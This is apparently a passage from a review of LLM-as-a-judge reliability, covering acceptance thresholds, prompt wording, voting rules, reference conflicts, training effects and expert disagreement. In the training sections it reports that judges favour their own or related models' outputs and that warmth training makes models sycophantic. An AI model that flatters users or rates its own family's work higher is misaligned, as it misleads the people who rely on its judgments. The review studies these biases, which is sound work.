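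The labeling rule makes this problem worse. The researchers labeled an answer "correct" if at least 54 of the 60 judges accepted it, and they counted every rejection of such an answer as an error. If the four judges that combined GPT-5.6 Terra or DeepSeek with the longest prompt rejected an answer because of a real flaw in its reasoning, and the other 56 accepted it, the study would record four false rejections, even though those four judges had followed their prompt.

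This may have happened often. Of the 150 false rejections that the longest prompt added, 125 were of answers with near agreement, where the majority set the label. The judges may have been wrong about those answers, but someone would have to read the reasoning to find out.

The same labels also inflate the average accuracy. When all 60 judges agree on an answer, that counts as 60 correct verdicts, even if they are all wrong. On the 553 answers whose labels came from the judges, the 99.2% "accuracy" measures agreement with the majority. On the 47 that people labelled, the judges were right 64.4% of the time. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that using the judges' consensus weakens their findings about accuracy.

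### The 47 ambiguous answers

The models made nearly four-fifths of their errors (1,004 of 1,267) on the 47 ambiguous answers, so the differences between models come mostly from how they treated those answers. On them, gpt-oss 120b was right 81.4% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 33.7%. When Gemini was wrong on these answers, it had nearly always accepted one that human labelers had rejected.

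| What changes | Verdicts that flip, all answers | Verdicts that flip, ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |

These figures are averages over pairs of judges that differ in only one respect. For the two models that differed most, 66.0% of the ambiguous verdicts flipped.

The figures for ambiguous answers are high partly by definition. An answer counts as ambiguous only if at least 7 of the 60 judges dissent, so two judges picked at random must disagree on at least 21% of such answers on average. The definition doesn't explain why changing the model flips twice as many verdicts as changing the prompt, and that comparison is the more useful result.

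Changing the reasoning effort flipped 13.5% of the ambiguous verdicts but had no significant overall effect, because the flips went both ways and roughly cancelled out. There were 504 errors with medium effort and 500 with low effort. Some of the flips would probably have happened if the same judge had graded the answers again. If so, random variation also accounts for some of the 17.5% that flipped when the prompt changed, and the prompt affects ambiguous answers less than that figure suggests.

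The average also obscures how differently the models responded to low effort. Qwen became stricter, with false acceptances falling from 38 to 28 and false rejections rising from 11 to 28. DeepSeek became more lenient, with false rejections falling from 43 to 29. These differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason to check a particular judge before reducing its reasoning effort to save money.

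The same study has some evidence that doesn't depend on the judges' own votes. The ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and the study compared their ratings with averages from 10 to 15 people per sentence. The judges were close to the human averages, with a mean deviation of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. But each model tended to rate either too high or too low, and its tendency was the same on both tasks. The choice of scale also affected the ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale.

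### Loosening only the wording

A cleaner test of the prompt keeps the task the same and changes only how much wrongdoing the rules tolerate. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using judges that read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then call the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. They wrote a strict policy and a lenient one that covered the same risks. The strict policy used phrases like "must not" and "any violation", and the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations".

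Each judge graded 200 records under both policies. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers rewrote a policy without changing its meaning. It shows how many more verdicts flipped after the rewrite than when the judge regraded the same records with an identical prompt.

| Judge | Flipped, strict to lenient | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Extra flips when only the phrasing changes |
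|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 | 3.6% |

Of the 516 verdicts that flipped between the strict and lenient policies, 515 went from unsafe to safe, which is the pattern a threshold shift should produce. With DeepSeek as the judge, the share of records judged safe rose by 70.5 percentage points, while the longest prompt in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study changed the acceptance rate by less than 2. Safety verdicts depend more on the judge's discretion than comparisons with a reference answer do, so a rubric for factual answers would probably have a smaller effect.

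The sample also contained many borderline records. They came from ASSEBench, a test collection in which each record has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record ambiguous if the two labels differ and clear if they match. About 10% of the collection is ambiguous, but the researchers made ambiguous records half of their main sample in order to study them.

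These labels give a rough idea of how many verdicts should have flipped. If the 200 records kept that even split, a judge that followed the human labels would have changed its verdict on only the 100 ambiguous records. DeepSeek changed 141, so at least 41 of its flips would have been on records that people judged the same way under both standards. Claude Haiku changed 64, so it would have kept its verdict on at least 36 records where people changed theirs. The human standards may not match the two policies exactly, but the comparison shows that judges can shift in the right direction and still change too many or too few verdicts.

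Some strict phrases seem to matter more than others. In another test, the researchers changed only the force of the rules, for example from "must not" to "should avoid". This produced at most 6.1% more flips than repeated runs did, and for DeepSeek it produced fewer. The much larger effect of the full lenient policy probably comes from wording about how serious a violation has to be, or from several changes together. For a judge of factual answers, the equivalent wording about seriousness would be a rule like "reject only clear and significant errors".

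In tests by Weng and colleagues, real changes to the rules flipped between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, while no rephrasing flipped more than 10.4% beyond what repeated runs did. These results don't support their conclusion that judges respond to both with "comparable strength". The 10.4% figure comes from Gemini 3 Flash, after a rewrite that changed only the sentence structure. For DeepSeek, the rephrasing with the largest effect, 9.1%, moved the exceptions to the front of the policy. Three independent annotators had confirmed that these rewrites kept the meaning the same.

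Still, even small effects of phrasing are a problem, because they also appeared on clear records. For GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, rephrasing produced 3.2% to 3.6% extra flips on all the ASSEBench records and 2.7% to 3.7% on the clear ones alone. A record that divides people under different standards isn't necessarily difficult for a judge.

The study also reports that between 18% and 43% of all flips were on clear records after the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning, and it treats these flips as failures. This is an upper bound on the effect of phrasing, because some of the flips would have happened anyway. In the clearest example, GPT-5.6-sol had a share of 31% but flipped no more often after a rewrite than with an identical prompt.

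Even irrelevant text can shift a threshold. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped. Most of these flips were from safe to unsafe, whereas random variation should produce flips in both directions. They suggest that the judges took the official-looking details as a sign that the policy was strict.

### A voting rule is also a threshold

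Some evaluators use a panel of judges, or run one judge several times, and combine the verdicts. The number of rejections needed to fail an answer sets the panel's threshold. Suppose three judges each wrongly reject 10% of accurate answers and catch 70% of inaccurate ones, and their errors are independent.

| The panel rejects an answer if | Accurate answers rejected | Inaccurate answers caught |
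|---|---|---|
| Any judge rejects it | 27.1% | 97.3% |
| At least two reject it | 2.8% | 78.4% |
| All three reject it | 0.1% | 34.3% |

The judges are the same in every row, but the first panel is very strict and the last is very lenient. The majority rule beats a single judge on both measures only because the judges' mistakes are independent. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them may help much less.

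### Unanimity at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used the most lenient of these rules to reduce false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 automated evaluators that check the tools' output. Each looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise, and sends the cases it flags to human analysts.

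In six months the evaluators flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million cases, and a second model didn't confirm 94% of those flags. That figure alone doesn't show which model was right. The second model checked only flagged cases, so it could remove flags but not add any.

The choice of model can greatly affect how many answers pass. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one evaluator, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team found that the quality of the answers was unchanged and that the drop came from the change in the evaluator.

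Rohlfs and colleagues chose a judge model for each evaluator. They had most evaluators run the same model up to five times and flag a case only if every run failed it. The runs stop as soon as one passes the case, so a panel usually needs little more than one call. They also softened the rubrics, telling judges to pass a response if the violation was a matter of opinion or affected only a small part of it.

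The original rubric for excessive praise failed a response for three phrases of praise in a short span. The new one fails a response only if it has at least five and the praise visibly displaces the educational content. If the judge has to count sentence by sentence to reach five, the response passes.

On a test set of 2,482 artificial cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that pointed to real failures rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The evaluators still caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures. But the researchers had removed borderline cases from that set, so this result doesn't show how many moderate failures the new system misses. They also used the 2,482 cases to choose the settings, so the improvement might be smaller on new cases.

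The number of real failures among the flags rose too, from 24 to 43. A more lenient threshold alone can't explain this increase, because it can only remove flags. Some of the judge models were new, and the team had added stricter wording to nine evaluators to target particular failures. The two counts are also not fully comparable, because the researchers checked every flag by hand after the change but had used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier ones.

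Voting probably explains only a small part of the reduction. With the rubric unchanged, going from one run to three cut flags by about 40% on average for three evaluators, including the one for factual accuracy. The other 60% remained after two more runs, so the judge mostly repeated its verdicts. Judging by the team's records, the rubrics seem to have mattered most. The final factual accuracy evaluator uses a single run, yet it flags 0.04% of the test cases, down from 1.93%.

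### A minority veto in Singapore

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem, as its judges accepted almost everything. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 92% of it valid.

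Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET's summary of the project, compares this to rubber-stamping. The models are older than those in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, and judging feedback on code is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, so the figures don't describe current judges of factual answers.

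A majority vote didn't help much, since most of the judges were lenient in the same way. Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto instead, which marks feedback as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. The published figures show how much the result depends on the number of rejections required:

| Rejections needed, out of 14 | Invalid feedback caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 74% |
| 4 (minority veto) | 30.9% |
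| 7 (majority rule) | 19.2% |
| 14 (unanimity) | 2% |

MagicSchool's unanimity rule would have been almost useless here. A veto by a single judge would catch the most invalid feedback, but it would accept only about 58% of the valid feedback, compared with 95.5% under the four-vote veto. About 26% of the invalid feedback would have passed under any voting rule, because no judge rejected it.

Missing votes also affected the threshold. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable at first. A missing vote had the same effect as a rejection under the majority rule, which required eight votes for "valid", but the same effect as an acceptance under the veto, which counts only rejections. After the data were repaired, the majority rule's largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback fell from 14.8 to 4.8 points. Missing votes had made little difference to the veto's largest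 error, which was 2.8 points after the repair.

The veto panel could make those small errors without being good at finding invalid feedback. One of its judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback on its own, although it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its d′ is about 1.1 and the panel's is about 1.2, so the two differ mainly in their thresholds. At these rates, Gemini would accept 81% of all the feedback and the panel would accept 93.5%, when about 92% is valid.

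The panel's estimate is close because the true figure happens to be near its break-even point of about 94%. Jain and colleagues chose four votes because that number gave the smallest error on their labelled data. For a system that was right only half the time, a panel with the same error rates would give an estimate of about 82%.

Jain and colleagues also tried estimating the judges' error rates directly. Their method uses a formula that calculates a reported score from true accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and fits it to all 14 models and all 14 judges at once. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points, larger than the veto's. With labelled feedback from five models, its error for the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

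The researchers' claim of a twofold improvement over the veto rests on a comparison that favours the new method. The veto's 2.8 points is its worst error across six models, while the new method's 1.2 is an average of six errors, each for a single model. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every system it grades, and Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed that a correction can go badly wrong when they differ.

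## How training shapes what a judge accepts

Two models can give different verdicts on the same prompt and answer because each applies what it learned in training. That training usually has several stages. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. Its developers then train it on people's judgments of its responses, so that it produces more responses people like (preference training). Some developers also train their models on graded examples to make them better judges.

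Any of these stages could move a judge's threshold, but it is hard to show that a particular one did. Developers rarely publish their training data, and two commercial models differ in so many ways that nobody can trace a difference in their verdicts to a single cause. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

### What the judge knows

A judge that can't answer a question has trouble grading answers to it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect using 160 questions that financial professionals wrote with full solutions, and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts graded 1,200 responses from six models. Five of those models also served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer.

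In one test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair, using its own answer as the reference. Its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong.

Questions that are hard to answer may also be hard to grade, so that drop alone doesn't prove that missing knowledge is the cause. Changing only the reference is a better test. These are the judges' kappas on a subset of the questions:

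| Reference | Judge could answer the question | Judge could not |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The human reference added 0.18 on questions the judge could already answer and 0.35 on questions it couldn't, as one would expect if the reference was supplying missing knowledge. Even with the reference, the judges still did worse on the questions they couldn't answer, so the difficulty of those questions probably explains some of the gap. The small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one.

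Kappa doesn't show whether a judge that lacks knowledge accepts too many answers or rejects too many. Feng and colleagues cite 2026 work which found that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* similarly found that quality ratings bunched near the top of the scale, and explains that most responses look strong in isolation. In signal detection terms, missing knowledge lowers a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and judges seem biased toward accepting when they are unsure.

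It is unclear how far this applies to borderline answers, because Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts either reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure.

### When the judge thinks the reference is wrong

A reference answer can also conflict with what the judge learned in training, and sometimes the judge is right. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

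In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts on purpose by taking questions from four collections and replacing each reference with a false one. The false reference was either a random answer of the same type or a plausible mistake. For the question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for instance, the random replacement for "Shere Khan" was "Bing Russell". Thirteen judges then graded one answer that matched the true reference and one that matched the false one. Their task was to grade against the reference provided, so a judge that did this perfectly would accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

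With the true references, GPT-4o was right 98.5% of the time on SciQ, a set of science questions. With random false references it was right 49.8% of the time. The breakdown for six of the judges shows that they failed in different ways:

| Judge | Accepts an answer that matches the false reference | Accepts the true answer despite the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reference-follower | 100% | 0% |
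| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B (thinking) | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B (thinking) | 94.4% | 25.4% |

A judge that ignored the reference and used only its own knowledge would score 0% and 100%. GPT-4o instead rejected nearly everything, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. The small thinking model accepted most answers, as if agreeing with either one was enough. The same conflict between reference and knowledge made one judge very strict and the other very lenient, although all six judges had judged answers correctly when given the true references.

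The loss of accuracy does seem to come from the conflict between the reference and what the judge learned in training. In another version of the test, the researchers used the judge's own mistaken answer as the false reference, and the loss almost disappeared. Judges also overruled the reference less often on facts that change quickly, which they presumably learned less firmly. They are most likely to overrule it on a well-known, stable fact, such as the date of the Moon landing.

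These controlled tests show how models grade when their knowledge conflicts with the reference, but not why they handle the conflict differently. A comparison of two versions of Qwen-3-30B comes closest to explaining it. With false references, the version trained for extended reasoning was right about 85% of the time, and the other was right 49% of the time. The first version also reasons at length before it grades, so the difference could come from its training or from the extra reasoning. Reasoning doesn't always help, since telling GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on SciQ from 49 points to 66. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.

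Random replacements are also a harsh test, because a careful human might assume that "Bing Russell" was a clerical error. With plausible false references, GPT-4o was right 77% of the time. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time even with random ones, so newer judges may rarely overrule a reference. Following the reference leads to grading errors when the reference is wrong, as with the physics markers that gave zero to correct answers because they had false solutions.

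### Learning to please

In preference training, people usually compare a model's responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. If they tend to choose agreeable or confident responses, the model may accept more answers when it grades, either because it has learned to be agreeable or because it has learned to treat a confident tone as a sign of quality.

The best way to check whether preference training changes what a judge accepts would be to have one model grade the same answers before and after that training. The closest evidence concerns how models answer questions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic, meaning more willing to tell users what they want to hear. This result may not apply to judges, because training for warmth is narrower than ordinary preference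 training, and a model that agrees with a user may not be equally lenient when grading answers.

Judges often lean towards acceptance. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compared models' ratings of how relevant documents are to a search with people's ratings. Every model overrated documents far more often than it underrated them. This could be because preference training teaches acceptance or, more simply, because plausible text looks relevant to a judge that doesn't examine it closely.

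Preference training alone can't explain why some judges are strict and others lenient on the same answers, because nearly all commercial chat models go through some form of it. If it does affect leniency, the differences must come from how each company does it, such as whom it hires as raters and what it tells them to reward. Companies rarely publish those instructions in full, so this explanation is an inference for now.

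### Learning from graded examples

A model trained as a judge learns to predict the verdicts that labellers gave to many answers. Those verdicts depend on the labellers' threshold for accepting an answer, so the model has to learn that threshold too. If the labellers rejected every answer like "July 1969", the model should learn to reject such answers, even if its prompt doesn't mention precision.

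Labellers follow very different rules. Thakur and colleagues told theirs to mark underspecified answers incorrect, such as "December" when the correct answer is "December 20". Krumdick and colleagues told theirs to fail a response if any part of it was wrong, which doesn't settle whether a merely vague answer should pass. When a question had several answers, Goloburda and colleagues accepted any correct part of the list. Models trained on different sets of these labels would probably disagree even if each reproduced its own labels correctly.

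*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit the labellers' biases and inconsistencies. This is plausible given how the training works, but it is not an experimental result.

Most existing datasets for this kind of training have only one human label per item, according to *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025). An answer that 60 of 100 people would accept can then get the same label as one that all 100 would accept. If different people label different items, the model also learns from a mixture of their thresholds for accepting an answer, and its own threshold may match none of them.

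The labeller is sometimes another model, and the trained judge may not adopt that model's standard. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes a judge trained on GPT-4's judgments. In the quiz test by Thakur and colleagues, JudgeLM 7B was much stricter than GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 Turbo is a later version of the model that JudgeLM learned from, and marking quiz answers differs from the scoring that JudgeLM trained on.

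Adding reference answers also changed GPT-4's scores and judgments for most of the samples in the JudgeLM study. JudgeLM was trained on these judgments too, and evaluators can change its preferences by giving it a different reference, with no further training. So a model's threshold is not completely fixed, even after it has been trained as a judge.

### Judging a relative's answers

Many models rate their own writing more highly than neutral readers do, which researchers call self-preference. Familiarity is a likely mechanism. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and it assigns a high probability to its own writing. If it also rates probable text more highly, its own answers get higher marks. Later work cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* linked the preference to how familiar the text is, and not only to whether a model from the judge's own family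 wrote it.

Self-preference is hard to measure, because a model that prefers its own answers might be right that they are better. Jinming Yang and colleagues addressed this by pairing responses of equal quality, so that any consistent preference would be bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes their study of 20 models, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). The study found that more capable models were no less biased, and in some comparisons were more biased. Having judges score several aspects of each response reduced the bias by about 31.5% on average.

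This is better evidence than a raw comparison of scores because it controls for quality, but that control depends on the paired responses being equally good, and the researchers didn't use human gold-standard labels. The test also makes the judge choose between two equally good responses, so even a slight preference decides the result. A judge that grades each answer separately against a reference could accept both.

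The relationship can also be indirect, because developers often train new models on text that other models have written. If a judge is related to the model that wrote the training text, it may reward the new model for having picked up a familiar style, which researchers call preference leakage. According to Tech Times, the judge and the model that wrote the text can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family. Outsiders can seldom rule out preference leakage, because most companies don't disclose where their training text came from.

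Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study because it was related to the model it was judging. But GPT-4o was strict with its own answers in *Beyond Case Law*, so other influences can outweigh this effect.

To tell whether a judge favours answers from its own model family or is lenient in general, we need at least two judges and answers from both of their families. Suppose model A accepts 90% of its own answers and 80% of model B's, while B accepts 80% of A's answers and 70% of its own. A is 10 points more lenient than B on both sets, and both judges accept more of A's answers, so A's higher acceptance rate for its own answers needn't be favouritism. Suppose instead that A accepts 90% of its own answers and 70% of B's, while B accepts 80% of both. A is now more lenient than B with its own answers and stricter with B's. A difference in general leniency can't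 explain this, though the figures still don't show which of the two judges is biased. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used answers from only one model, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations for Gemini.

### Length, tone and citations

If the responses people preferred in training were often longer or cited more sources, a model could learn to rely on length or citations instead of checking the content. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested how judges react to such cues, including an emotional tone, padding, an invented citation and a claim that most people prefer one of the responses. They also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition, to separate the effect of the cue from random variation.

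Seven of the judges were ordinary language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. Swapping the order of the responses changed at most 6 in 100 of the newer judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for the older two. But the newer judges reacted to tone and citations at least as strongly. Padding a response helped it with GPT-3.5 Turbo but hurt it with the 2026 models. This suggests that how length affects a judge's verdict depends on its training, but too much else changed between 2024 and 2026 for the test to show this.

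In all of these tests, the judges chose the better of two responses based on six criteria, only one of which was accuracy. The researchers note that judges of single answers remain untested. In the tests of tone and padding, both original responses had the right final answer, and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent. A judge that switches to the other response after a change of tone may therefore not have misjudged accuracy.

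The verdicts on citations are also hard to interpret. The study's other eight judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. A typical one chose the better response 66% of the time without a citation, but only 41% of the time when that response had one. The drop could reflect a serious bias against citations, but the judges may have had good reason to distrust these citations, which were fake and in some cases implausible.

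Cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that the decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude the tests of tone and of citations on the better response. If judges of single answers work the same way, padding or a claimed majority would mostly affect borderline answers.

Lukassen and colleagues also came close to a before-and-after test of training. They tested Qwen3.8-27B and two decision models made by training it further, Perplexity Decider and Clef. A sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse response changed, beyond chance, 6 in 100 of the original model's verdicts and 26 and 27 in 100 for the two further-trained versions.

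The researchers say their design can't separate the effect of training from the effects of how the models were asked to respond. Training is an obvious possible cause because all three models share a starting point. But the original model also wrote a short explanation before its verdict, while the other two returned only probabilities, and the request had a different format. The researchers also decline to attribute differences between models to training data, because the data aren't public.

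### A warning from school science

Peng He, Zhaohui Li and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 12 units of school science material on nine criteria, each from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average rating of 2.18, GPT-4o 2.81 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.96. (Their paper is also called *Judging the Judges* but is unrelated to the study by Thakur and colleagues.)

The paper suggests training as a "possible explanation". Anthropic trains Claude with Constitutional AI, which favours "helpful, honest, and harmless" responses, and the researchers think this probably makes Claude's scoring more conservative. They attribute the similarity between the other two models partly to training on images and sound as well as text. But the three models differ in data, size and training methods, and any of these differences could have produced the scores. It also isn't obvious that being careful about harm would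 make a model stricter about lesson plans.

Later results don't support the idea that Claude models are strict judges in general. On hard exam questions, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted far more answers than it wrongly rejected, while GPT-5.6 Terra did the opposite. The models and the task were different, so this doesn't refute the explanation for Claude Sonnet 4. But if Anthropic's general approach to training made its models strict, the strictness should show up more consistently.

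The study can't show that Claude was too strict. All 12 units came from programmes already recognised for high quality, so a judge that gave everything full marks would have looked excellent. Gemini nearly did this, as its average of 2.96 means that at least 95% of its ratings were 3s. Without poor units for comparison, we can't tell whether Gemini recognised good material or would have praised anything.

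Two experts reviewed the ratings and agreed with 87% of Gemini's scores but only 37% of Claude's. They could see the models' scores and reasons, which may have influenced them. Their kappa with each other was also only 0.29 to 0.49, depending on the subject. However, they accepted 82% of Claude's reasons, so their disagreement with Claude was mostly about what score the material deserved.

That looks like a difference in threshold. In one lesson, students tested ways of keeping water warm. Claude gave the lesson a 1 because students "were not explicitly required to articulate why their design worked", while Gemini gave it a 3 because they analysed real data and improved their designs. The models disagreed about whether an implicit opportunity to reason was enough, much as the Thai bar examiners disagreed about a rule that a candidate had applied but not named. The study is evidence that models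 disagree in this way, but not that training caused the disagreement.

### An experiment that would isolate training

Researchers could test whether training sets a judge's threshold for accepting answers by training two copies of one base model on the same answers with different labels. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are clearly accurate, 400 are clearly inaccurate and 200 are borderline. The researchers label the borderline answers accurate for one copy and inaccurate for the other. They keep everything else the same, including the grading prompt and the order of the examples. Both copies then grade new answers.

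If the labels move only the threshold, the copies should agree on clear answers and disagree on borderline ones. The researchers would need to train several copies on each set of labels with different random seeds, because even copies trained on identical labels can differ by chance.

60% of the answers count as accurate under the lenient labels but only 40% under the strict ones, so a copy might learn to say "accurate" more often without learning anything about borderline answers. A third training set could test this by keeping the strict labels but dropping 333 of the clearly inaccurate answers, which raises the accurate share to 60%. If copies trained on this set still reject borderline answers, they have learned the rule, but if they start accepting them, they have mainly learned how often to say "accurate".

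Leaving one kind of borderline answer out of the training would show how far the training generalizes. Copies that have learned to reject "July 1969" as too imprecise might also become stricter about "Probably 20 July 1969", which is precise but hedged.

The last step would be to give the strict copies a rubric that explicitly accepts a month and year. If they then accept "July 1969", evaluators can correct an inherited threshold by adding a sentence to the prompt. If they still reject it, evaluators would have to retrain the judge or choose another one.

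## What disagreement reveals, and what agreement does not

When two judges disagree about an answer such as "July 1969", their verdicts alone don't show why. One judge may be stricter, the rubric may lack a rule, or one verdict may be due to chance and might change on a second run. These causes need different remedies, and a few tests can usually distinguish them.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
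|---|---|---|
| Run each judge again on the same answer | A judge changes its own verdict | Random variation |
| Compare the judges on many answers | One is nearly always stricter | Different thresholds |
| Add the missing rule to the rubric | The judges converge | A gap in the rubric |
| Give both judges the relevant evidence | The judges converge | Missing knowledge |
| Ask several experts | The experts split | An ambiguous question or answer |
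| Ask several experts | The experts agree with one another but not with the reference | A faulty reference |

This procedure combines tests that researchers have used separately, and is not an established protocol. It starts with the cheapest test and ends with the experts. A split can have more than one cause, so finding one cause is no reason to skip the remaining tests.

### Noise within one judge

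A language model normally picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured this by having three open models judge the same items three times with identical prompts and settings. In the SummaC test, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarised. Accuracy in the table is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%.

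| Judge | Alpha across three runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The judges were even less consistent when they compared chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, with alphas between 0.27 and 0.56. Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. But consistency depends heavily on the setup. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, which suppressed step-by-step reasoning where possible, a smaller Qwen model was almost perfectly consistent on the same benchmark.

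Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off random sampling makes judges less accurate, but the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A better reason to leave sampling on for this test is that without it, a judge repeats its verdict even when the answer falls at its threshold, so repeated runs don't reveal which verdicts were close.

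Three runs may be too few to show that a judge's verdict varies. A judge that accepts an answer 70% of the time gives the same verdict on all three runs 37% of the time, but on all ten of ten runs only 3% of the time. If two such judges each ran once, they would disagree 42% of the time, even though they are equally strict. But if one judge accepts the answer in nine runs out of ten and the other in two, noise can't be the main cause of their disagreement.

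### Threshold, rule or knowledge

If the judges still disagree when they grade the answer again, the next step is to check whether one judge is stricter on other answers. If they disagree on 20 of 500 answers and neither is stricter overall, each should reject about half of those 20. A split at least as lopsided as 18 to 2 would happen by chance about once in 2,500 tries, while one at least as lopsided as 13 to 7 would happen about a quarter of the time.

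Even a count of 18 to 2 could come from a single missing rule. If all 18 answers are dates without a day, the judges may differ only about how precise a date must be. A general difference in threshold is more likely if the 18 also include hedged answers, rounded numbers and incomplete lists.

An evaluator can test for a missing rule by adding "a month and year is enough" to the rubric, having both judges grade again, and then trying the opposite rule. If both judges accept "July 1969" under one rule and reject it under the other, they only needed to be told which standard to use. If they still disagree on hedged answers and incomplete lists, their thresholds probably differ too. Weng and colleagues found that rephrasing a prompt flips some verdicts, so the test needs a control in which the judges grade the same answers with a reworded prompt that adds no rule. The control would show how many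 verdicts change from rewording alone.

The test for missing knowledge works the same way. If a judge rejected "21 July 1969" but accepts it after seeing the universal time of Armstrong's first step, it probably lacked that fact. But a judge might acknowledge the fact and still reject the answer because the reference gives 20 July. In that case, the rubric needs a rule about when a judge may overrule the reference.

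### How much experts disagree

If neither rules nor evidence can settle a disagreement between LLM judges, experts may disagree about the answer too. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, three reviewers independently marked each of 45 written solutions to exam-style cases, using the same rubric. The highest and lowest marks for each solution were 23.9 points apart on average, on a 100-point scale where 50 is a pass.

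Nagl and colleagues call this spread comparable to an earlier result by Hufeld, who had 23 graders mark 15 beginners' law exams. There the gap between the highest and lowest grade averaged 6.47 points on the 18-point German scale. The BenGER gap was 5.2 points on that scale. But the gap between the extremes grows with the number of graders, and BenGER had only three. If the grades follow a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 3.1 points in BenGER and 1.7 in Hufeld's study, so the BenGER reviewers disagreed nearly twice as much.

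In BenGER, individual reviewers' scores for a solution vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 14 points on the 100-point scale. If the average reviewer would give a solution 60, two reviewers would disagree about whether it passes about 36% of the time. The main LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was typically 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average. A gap of that size between a judge and a single reviewer is therefore weak evidence that the judge is wrong.

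The six LLM judges in BenGER also had different thresholds. Some marked more strictly than others, but five of them ranked the 12 systems almost as the sixth, GPT-5.4-mini, did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97.

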